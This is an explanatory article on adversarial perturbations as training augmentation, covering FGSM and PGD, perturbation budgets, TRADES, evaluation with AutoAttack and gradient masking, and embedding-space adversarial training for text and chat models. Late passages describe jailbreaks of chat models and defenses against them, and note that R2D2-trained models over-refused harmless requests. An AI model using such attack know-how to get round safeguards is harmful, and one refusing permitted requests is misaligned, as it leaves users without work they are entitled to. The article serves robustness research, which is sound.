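# Adversarial Perturbations as Training Data Augmentation: Size Limits and Effects on Robustness

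## What adversarial perturbations and data augmentation are

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine learning model's input, computed from the model itself, that raises the model's error on that input. Data augmentation adds altered copies of existing examples to a training set. Developers combine the two by perturbing training images against the current model and training on the results with their original labels. Researchers have done this since 2013, at first hoping to reduce errors on ordinary images and later mainly to defend models against deliberate attack.

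### Training on altered copies

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the classifier's parameters θ, a large set of adjustable numbers. To set them, developers collect images x with correct labels y and choose a loss function L(θ, x, y), which grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. Training adjusts θ in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the training set.

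A low average error on the training set does not guarantee a low error on new images. A classifier with many parameters can overfit, which means it learns quirks specific to its training images, and data augmentation is one of the standard remedies. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a three-pixel shift or a left-right flip, so the developer can add the altered copy as another "cat" without paying anyone to label it. Researchers working on handwritten digits trained on shifted, rotated and sheared copies in the mid-1990s, and elastic distortions followed in 2003. The method assumes that the change leaves the label correct, which is not the case when a 6 is rotated by half a turn and becomes a 9 that is still labeled "6".

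A random shift or rotation takes no account of the classifier under training. An adversarial perturbation depends on it entirely.

### The perturbation and its budget

The change δ is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value of x, and the perturbed image is x + δ. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that a network classifies correctly. The network misclassifies x + δ, although the two pictures look identical to a person. In training, the model can also learn from a δ that raises the loss without changing the answer. Most methods find δ from the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient to take one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps.

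Without a limit on δ the problem is trivial, since one could replace the panda with a picture of a bus. The limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest size of δ allowed, and "size" needs a definition. Two are common:

- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. Every value may move by up to ε, and all of them may do so at once.
- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²). A large change in one place uses up budget that is then missing elsewhere.

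Digital images usually store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so they write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range.

| l∞ budget | Pixel levels | Share of the range | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.4% | smallest step in an 8-bit image |
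| 4/255 | 4 | 1.6% | standard for ImageNet |
| 8/255 | 8 | 3.1% | standard for CIFAR-10 |
| 0.25 | about 64 | 25% | early work on MNIST digits |

Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, three per pixel. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74. The usual l2 budget for such images is 0.5, which allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly, or half the range if applied to a single value. The meaning of a budget also depends on how the inputs are scaled. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled a large image network with ε = 0.007. Because that network rescales its inputs, this corresponds to 1/255 of the original pixel range.

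Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation for why such small perturbations can change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output increases by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. The effect therefore grows with n, while the l∞ size of the change stays at ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

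### The first papers

Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and credits two groups with independently finding in 2013 how to compute them by gradient optimisation. One of these groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change with the smallest l2 norm that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label assorted photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two pixel levels.

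Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. Adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy on handwritten digits to zero, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%. The changes also affected a second network trained on entirely different digits. When they were scaled up to 0.1, that network misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size.

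This suggested that adversarial examples reveal something general about how networks learn, and that training on them might help. The group considered ordinary deformations inefficient because they come from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of what the model already handles well. So they kept a pool of adversarial examples, refreshed it continually and mixed it into the training data. A small network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a standard penalty on large weights and about 1.3% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers, so this first success did not come from altered images alone.

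It was also slow, because each example needed its own lengthy optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that with the one-step method and gave equal weight in the loss to the clean image and its perturbed copy. With ε = 0.25 on digits, test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on a test set of 10,000. A larger network overfitted without the perturbed copies and had an error of 1.14%. With them, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs, statistically level with the best earlier result of its kind. The error on attacked digits fell much further, from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that error at 86% to 90%, so the improvement came from the direction of the perturbation.

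Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished adversarial perturbation from ordinary data augmentation. Ordinary augmentation adds inputs that a test set may contain, such as a shifted digit. An adversarially perturbed digit almost never occurs by chance, but it is useful because it exposes an error the model makes. The procedure copies the label from the nearby original digit, and nobody checks it.

### Two aims

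The 2014 experiments made the classifier slightly more accurate and much less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and later work separated these two benefits.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) was the turning point for defence. It first fixes the set of perturbations an attacker may use, then minimises the average, over training images, of the largest loss any perturbation in that set can cause. If that worst-case loss is small, no permitted attack succeeds. The perturbed images are used to approach a security guarantee, so some loss of accuracy on ordinary images may be acceptable. NIST lists this method, adversarial training, among the few defences that have held up against stronger attacks, but notes that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data and requires more computation.

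The other aim is better generalisation, meaning fewer mistakes on new images, whether clean or degraded by bad weather and cheap cameras. This aim involves no attacker and needs no guarantee, which changes the meaning of ε. A defender sets ε by what an attacker might do and has to accept the consequences. Someone who wants a better classifier can tune ε like any other training setting, choosing whatever value helps, even one too small to stop any serious attack.

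### Clean, robust and corruption accuracy

These different aims require different measures of success. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within a stated budget. A robust accuracy figure means little without the norm and ε that define this budget. Corruption accuracy is the share it classifies correctly among images with noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage.

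Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, so an image counts as an error if even one perturbation makes the model misclassify it. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that this gives only an upper bound, and that a badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Corruption accuracy is an average over corruptions such as fog, which are not chosen to fool a particular classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) draws this distinction between worst-case and average performance. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on another, so later results need all three measures.

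*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at an l∞ budget of 8/255. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images.

A handful of test sets recur throughout the literature:

- **MNIST** consists of grey-scale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, nearly all of them plain black and white.
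- **CIFAR-10** holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and airplanes; CIFAR-100 is its hundred-class sibling.
- **ImageNet** holds much larger photographs in a thousand classes.
- **MNIST-C**, which *MNIST-C* (2019) introduced, applies 15 corruptions to the digits, selected so that a person still reads the same digit.
- **ImageNet-C** and **CIFAR-10-C** come from Hendrycks and Dietterich. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and they ask researchers to keep these corruptions out of training.

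Papers often report ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error (mCE) instead of accuracy. To calculate mCE, researchers divide a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's, then average the ratios and express the result as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

Researchers commonly test robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by a wide margin. Robustness figures from before 2020 are therefore somewhat suspect unless someone has since retested the models.

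### Large enough to teach, small enough to keep the label

A perturbation used as training data must be large enough for the model to learn something from it, but small enough that the original label is still correct.

At the lower end of perturbation size, an 8-bit image cannot store a change much smaller than one level, and a change that barely moves the loss adds little to what the model learns from the clean image. At the upper end, an l∞ budget of 0.5 lets every pixel value move to the middle of the range, which can turn any image into a uniform grey square with no recognizable object. Somewhere between these extremes, the label a careful human would give (the oracle label) stops matching the one in the training set.

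How large a perturbation can be before it changes the true label depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues could justify 0.25 for MNIST because each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink", and people read the perturbed digits easily. The limit is lower for photographs, where shading and texture carry much of the content. The benchmark budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 are conventions from earlier literature, which Croce and colleagues adopted on the understanding that any perturbation within them should preserve the true label. That expectation is reasonable for a whole dataset, but it does not confirm that each image keeps its label or that the same budget is best for training.

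Most of the evidence on these questions concerns images, because a pixel value can change slightly in either direction and the result is still an image. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for speech, video, text and security software, but NIST notes that other fields add their own constraints. Text is discrete, so you can't change a word by 3%, and even a one-word substitution can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A perturbed program file must still run. Neither ε nor the findings about its best value apply to such data without further work.

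## Generating a perturbation and training on it

The worst perturbation within a budget is the δ that maximises the loss. FGSM and PGD approximate it by following the gradient. The perturbed image is then used to compute the training loss. Each training step changes the model, so the next step needs new perturbations.

### One gradient: FGSM

Let g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. For a small δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

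L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Only the sum depends on δ. Under an l∞ budget each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so one can maximise each term on its own: δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive, and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

Under an l∞ budget, a pixel value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly, because moving one pixel value doesn't reduce how far the others can move. An l2 budget is shared across all pixel values, so the best small change is proportional to the gradient, δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

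FGSM needs only one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute all the entries of g. But the expansion holds only close to x, and FGSM jumps straight to the edge of the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied FGSM to an ImageNet classifier with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% across this sixteenfold range. When they instead took many small steps towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, the network misclassified more than 99% of the images.

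*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the approximation more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one can check whether an image and its perturbed copy lie on the same linear piece. They usually do not, and the network is more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This is evidence against a literal reading of the linear explanation of adversarial examples, and a reason to recompute the gradient partway through the perturbation.

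### Many gradients: PGD

Projected gradient descent splits the jump into k smaller steps of size α. For an l∞ budget it works as follows:

1. **Random start.** Draw each δᵢ at random between −ε and ε.
2. **Signed gradient step.** Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and add α times its sign to δ.
3. **Projection.** Set any δᵢ above ε back to ε, and any δᵢ below −ε back to −ε.
4. **Clipping.** Set any pixel value of x + δ that has left the valid range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end of that range.
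5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until k gradient steps are complete.

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Ten steps of the same size are now common. With a random start of +5, a pixel value of 100 begins at 105. If the gradient is positive, the first step moves it to 107. A second positive gradient would move it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then turns negative because the other pixel values have also moved, the third step lowers it to 106. FGSM would have moved it to 108 in its single step. A pixel value of 252 can rise by only three levels because values are clipped at 255.

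PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. One run per image is therefore enough in training, especially as the image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their experiments do not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, and the conjecture assumes informative gradients, which not every network has.

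### Why random noise is a weak substitute

A linear classifier shows how much the direction of the perturbation matters. Suppose it computes a score s = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, where each weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. It predicts "frog" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. The perturbation budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314.

An adversarial change moves every value by 0.0314 in the direction that lowers the score. Each value contributes 0.05 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.00157, and all the contributions have the same sign:

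3,072 × 0.00157 ≈ 4.8

Now move every value by the same 0.0314, but choose each sign by tossing a coin. The contributions are as large as before, but about half are positive and half negative, so the average change in the score is zero. What remains is the imbalance between the two halves. The variances of independent contributions add up, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of their number:

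√3,072 × 0.00157 ≈ 0.09

The adversarial change is larger by a factor of 3,072 / √3,072 = √3,072, or about 55. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a score of 2.4 means a 92% probability of "frog". The adversarial change lowers this to 8%. A change with random signs typically leaves the probability between 91% and 92%.

More noise does not close the gap, because for one standard deviation to reach 4.8, each pixel value would have to move by about 443 levels, which is more than the whole range. Half of the random changes also make a frog picture easier to classify by raising its score. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as a search for the hard examples among all the noisy copies of an image. Training on Gaussian noise is useful against noisy or blurred photographs, but it rarely includes the inputs on which the model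 fails worst.

The factor of 55 depends on the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the adversarial effect to grow in proportion to that number if the weights keep their size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that the weights get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Developers usually start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n for n inputs, so that the outputs of a layer keep the same scale. The adversarial effect then grows in proportion to √n. If every weight has size 1/√n, an adversarial change of 8/255 to each input moves the score by 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and by 12 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by 0.03 in both cases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved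 the √n growth for most common network designs before training and also observed it in trained networks, although strong regularisation weakened it.

### The worst-case loss as a gradient penalty

The derivation of FGSM also gives an estimate of the damage. With δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), each term of the sum becomes ε|gᵢ|, so

worst-case loss ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₁

where the l1 norm ‖g‖₁ = Σ|gᵢ| is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For an l2 budget, the l2 norm of the gradient takes its place. To first order, then, training on perturbed images is the same as training on clean ones with a penalty on large input gradients. The penalty makes the loss flatter around each training image. It is also older than adversarial examples: Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the l2 version to a 1991 method called double backpropagation, which aimed at better generalisation.

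The approximation fails once ε is large enough for the loss's curvature to matter. This happens even in the linear example, because the logistic loss is not linear in the score. At a score of 2.4, the clean loss is 0.087. For a budget of 1/255, the formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.14, and the true value is 0.15. For 8/255, it predicts 0.49, but the true value is 2.50. FGSM still finds the worst perturbation here because it uses only the signs of the gradient, but the penalty greatly understates the increase in loss.

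Results for deep networks have been mixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order prediction closely matched their experiments. But in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network with a gradient penalty and measured 95.3% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, identified one reason for such failures. Many networks use the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, so their gradient can jump between neighbouring points. A penalty on the gradient at x then says little about the loss nearby. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the same penalty to two versions of one network. The ReLU version lost much of its clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness, while a version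 with smooth functions came close to the result of adversarial training. They then trained a large ImageNet model that uses smooth functions throughout, and compared it with one trained on three-step PGD at 4/255:

| Test budget (l∞) | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% | 0.4 |
| 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% | 1.2 |
| 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% | 4.5 |

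The gap widens as the budget grows, as expected from a first-order approximation. The comparison may be biased in favor of the penalty at the smaller budgets, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not train a separate adversarial model for each budget.

A small gradient does not prove robustness either. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, which made their input gradients small and unstable in direction. The accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network under PGD rose from 5% to 56%, but perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network still fooled these classifiers. The damaging inputs were still within the budget, but PGD could not find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can mislead developers during training as well as testing, because PGD then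 produces both weak training samples and high accuracy figures.

### Three training losses

Once the perturbation exists, there are several ways to train on it. Mądry and colleagues use perturbed samples only:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y)

PGD approximates the maximum over all δ within the budget, and clean images serve only as starting points.

Goodfellow and colleagues keep the clean sample in the loss (mixed training):

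α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + δ, y)

Their equal weighting corresponds to α = 0.5, and they did not try other values. In the gradient approximation for small ε, the clean half contributes no penalty, so the total is the clean loss plus (ε/2)‖g‖₁. To first order, mixed training at a budget of 8/255 is equivalent to training on perturbed samples only at 4/255. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues used a variant that needs less compute. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with perturbed versions and gave each of these a weight of 0.3.

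The third loss, TRADES, comes from Zhang and colleagues. They split the robust error into two parts: images that the model misclassifies even without a perturbation, and images that it classifies correctly but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted perturbation pushes them across. The loss has a term for each part:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max D(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the labels, and D measures how far two such lists differ. The factor β sets how much weight robustness gets relative to accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the model's prediction most, whether or not the original prediction was right. At δ = 0 both the difference and its gradient are zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation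 of 0.001.

The three losses use the label differently. Training on perturbed samples, alone or mixed with clean ones, assumes that the label y is correct for x + δ. TRADES applies y only to the clean image and trains the model to give similar predictions for the clean and perturbed images, so it can also use unlabelled images. It still assumes that the perturbation has not changed what the image shows, because otherwise the predictions should differ.

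Zhang and colleagues compared the losses on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, with a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed samples only | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| Clean plus perturbed samples | 85.3% | 45.9% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |

With β = 1, TRADES did slightly better than the other losses on both measures. A larger β improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. In a smaller network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

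Mixed training did much worse on ImageNet. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) tested networks with a 2,000-step attack, limited to 16/255, that targeted a random wrong class. Training on clean and perturbed images together gave 20.9% accuracy, and removing the clean images raised it to 39.2%. Xie and Yuille traced most of the difference to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values by their average and spread over a batch. Clean and perturbed images have different averages and spreads, so a single estimate fits neither. With separate normalisation for each kind, mixed training reached 38.3%, which suggests the clean images were not harmful in themselves. But the network then has two settings, one accurate on clean images and one robust, and its user does not know which kind of image will arrive. AdvProp, the method in *Adversarial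 Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), uses the same separation to improve clean accuracy.

TRADES can also produce gradient masking, which its early results did not show. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, repeated the training on CIFAR-100 with different random seeds. One run scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a normal difference. Another run with identical settings scored 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack because of gradient masking, so a developer who went by PGD accuracy would have picked the worse model. Masking occurred in seven of ten runs at these settings (β = 3, batches of 256 images), in none with β = 6, and in all ten with β = 1. Li and colleagues suspect the second term of the loss, which is low whenever PGD fails to separate the two predictions, even if it fails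 because the gradients have become useless.

### Why the perturbations must be new each time

Each iteration of adversarial training computes perturbations for a batch of images against the current parameters, updates the parameters on the resulting loss and discards the perturbations. The update treats the perturbation δ as a constant, although δ depends on the parameters θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this: if δ is the true maximiser and the loss is smooth, the gradient computed at x + δ is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds strictly for a ReLU network attacked with a few PGD steps, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

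It would be much cheaper to perturb the training set once and store it, as one can with rotated images. Mądry and colleagues' tests on their finished CIFAR-10 model show why this does not work. The model classified 87.3% of the clean images correctly. On images perturbed with seven PGD steps, the result depended on the network that had supplied the gradients:

- 86.0% for perturbations computed on a copy trained only on clean images
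- 64.2% for perturbations computed on a second, independently trained robust copy
- 50.0% for perturbations computed on the model itself.

Perturbations generated from an ordinary network lower the robust model's accuracy by barely one percentage point, so training on them would improve it little. A stored set of perturbations would likewise become less useful as training progressed.

Generating perturbations during training adds computing time. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. Each attack step needs another pair, so k attack steps multiply the number of passes by k + 1. For three steps, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted eight passes instead of two and measured 2.94 seconds per batch instead of 0.75. Their gradient penalty needed five passes and 1.85 seconds. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson,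 Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training step with the usual ten attack steps at nine times the normal amount. Counting passes would give eleven times, probably because that count ignores that an attack step can skip the gradients of the parameters. Training their best model on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

One-step attacks only double the number of passes, but training on them causes other problems. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM could classify perturbed images better than clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable perturbation, and the networks had learned to infer the label from it. To prevent this, they recommended computing the perturbation from the model's predicted label or an unlikely class instead. One-step training can also cause catastrophic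 overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to many-step attacks.

### Preparing the perturbations in advance

In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to move all the added computation out of the training loop. Their Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA) is a separate generator network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation in a single pass. The perturbation can change each pixel value by at most 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

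Wang and colleagues train the generator for ten passes through the data to maximise a classifier's loss. To stop the generator from specialising in one classifier, they give the classifier new random weights at the start of each pass and keep them fixed until the next. They then freeze the generator and use it like any other image operation while training the real model. Developers can reuse it for other models and combine it with cropping, colour changes or random erasing.

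On CIFAR-10, a model trained with UAA, random erasing and a policy called AugMix had 92.3% clean accuracy and 48.8% accuracy under PGD. Training took just under seven hours on one graphics card, compared with 10 hours and 43 minutes for PGD-based adversarial training. A version with UAA and RandAugment, a policy that applies random image operations, took two hours and reached 33.6% under PGD. The budget mattered a good deal. For the UAA, random erasing and AugMix combination, Wang and colleagues report:

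| Generator budget (l∞) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.8% | 37.5% |
| 0.03 | 92.3% | 48.8% |
| 0.05 | 90.8% | 42.0% |
| 0.1 | 64.8% | 17.5% |

The generator is only partly responsible for these figures. UAA without the other operations gave 25.1% accuracy under PGD, while random erasing and AugMix without UAA gave 33.6%. Much of that 33.6% came from soft labels, which assign a little probability to every wrong class. Adding soft labels to RandAugment alone raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.4% to 43.5%.

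The attacks in these tests also look too weak. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM at the same budget, yet the adversarially trained comparison model scored 68.0% under PGD and 49.0% under FGSM. On CIFAR-100, the UAA model also did better against PGD (30.5%) than against FGSM (19.5%). Wang and colleagues attribute the 68.0% to the comparison model having trained on the same PGD attack, but this does not explain why FGSM, which takes only a single step, lowered its accuracy more. They did not run AutoAttack, which is designed to catch such cases. The comparison model's clean accuracy of 78.5% was also well below the 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017.

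UAA may be a useful augmentation that needs little compute, but the published tests do not establish that it can replace perturbations computed against the current model. Its design also gives reason to doubt that it can. The frozen generator always produces the same perturbation for the same input, so it can't adapt as the model learns to handle its patterns. It was also trained to fool classifiers with random weights, which had not learned anything about the images.

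### Perturbing text through its embeddings

Language models first split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token by a vector of numbers called an embedding. Although words cannot change in small steps, a perturbation can be added to these vectors as it is to pixel values.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) made this practical for the large models of the time. It aimed to improve results on ordinary text rather than to produce adversarial sentences. It limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, measured across the whole input, and each of the K attack steps follows the normalised gradient. A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no word, so nobody can read the altered sample to check its label. Keeping the original label relies entirely on the assumption that a small enough change preserves the meaning.

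FreeLB also makes better use of computation than PGD training. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra work. PGD training discards these parameter gradients at every step but the last, while FreeLB averages them over all K steps and then updates the model once. Each sentence thus contributes K perturbed versions to the update, as if the batch were K times larger. FreeLB still needs K forward and backward passes where ordinary training needs one.

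On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the average score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains are modest, but in image models adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. FreeLB is still used, and still criticized for the compute it requires. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a logical-reasoning competition entry in which, on a small model, FreeLB matched a consistency penalty that required less compute. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

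Researchers have returned to using perturbations for defense in chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. An earlier method, R2D2, trained on jailbreak prompts made of real tokens, but finding these prompts takes a lot of compute because it requires searching over token combinations. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embeddings instead.

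CAT starts from a set of harmful requests, each with a safe reply and an unsafe one. Ten gradient steps find a perturbation of the request's embeddings that makes the unsafe reply more likely. The model then trains on the perturbed request to make the safe reply more likely and the unsafe reply less likely. Another loss term, computed on unperturbed ordinary conversations, preserves the model's usefulness. Without such a term, a model can reach a low loss by refusing everything. The l2 norm of each token's perturbation is limited to 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding, depending on the model. Because the limit is per token, a longer prompt allows a larger total change.

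Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The models became substantially more resistant to three automated jailbreak attacks that use real text and were not used in training. In the best cases, no attack succeeded. Robustness to small continuous changes therefore carried over to quite different, discrete changes. R2D2 required 299 times as much computation for training.

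The models kept most of their usefulness. The study also corrected an error in earlier tests, which had measured safety with the formatting that chat models expect around a user's message, but usefulness without it. With the formatting, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones only in grammar. Models trained with CAT refused far fewer. The evidence is limited, since the robustness tests used 40 harmful requests and the refusal test used 40 harmless ones.

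*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) refines the method by giving more weight to harder perturbed examples, and reports fewer successful attacks with similar compute. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) asked why training on perturbed embeddings would protect against real prompts. For a simplified type of language model, they proved an upper bound on the error under attack that shrinks as the embedding budget used in training grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. A training method based on this result gave real language models a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and remaining useful.

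## Attack strength and the robustness gained against attacks

A budget of 8/255 limits how far an attack may change each pixel value. An attack's strength is how much damage it does within that limit, which depends on how well it searches the permitted changes. A weak attack produces poor training samples, and testing with one overstates the model's accuracy under attack.

### Attacks with the same budget

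A PGD attack that starts from the clean image and takes ten steps of 0.5/255 can change each pixel value by at most 5/255, so it cannot reach a perturbation limit of 8/255. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by up to 20/255 in total, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255 and reverse direction where the gradient changes sign.

PGD finds a local maximum of the loss near its starting point, but the loss may be higher elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues found that different starts usually end at similar losses, but measuring worst-case robustness requires catching the exceptions too. Careful testers therefore repeat the attack from several random points and count an image as an error if any run succeeds. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested small networks on grey-scale pictures of clothing, using three random starts and 20 steps, each a quarter of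 the perturbation budget. The loss levelled off before the last step, so more steps would have added little.

An attack's strength also depends on its loss. The usual cross-entropy loss has a gradient proportional to the probability that the model gives to wrong labels. If the model is almost certain of its answer, this gradient nearly vanishes, and rounding can reduce it to zero. A loss that compares the raw scores of the right label and the highest-scoring wrong one still gives a usable gradient, which is why AutoAttack includes both kinds of loss.

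Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attacked several CIFAR-10 networks of the same design in three ways, always at 8/255:

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 83.8% | 69.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ten-step PGD | 79.4% | 54.4% | 50.6% | 46.2% |
| TRADES | 78.5% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 46.5% |

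For the network trained on PGD, each stronger attack lowers accuracy by about four points. The network trained on FGSM has the highest accuracy under FGSM but zero accuracy under PGD, so a developer who tested only with FGSM would pick the least robust of the three adversarially trained networks.

The difference between one-step and multi-step attacks grows with the budget, because the linear approximation behind FGSM gets worse farther from the clean image. At 3/255, the network trained on ten-step PGD has almost the same accuracy under FGSM and PGD (70.9% and 70.5%). At 17/255, its accuracy is 31.5% under FGSM and 17.0% under PGD.

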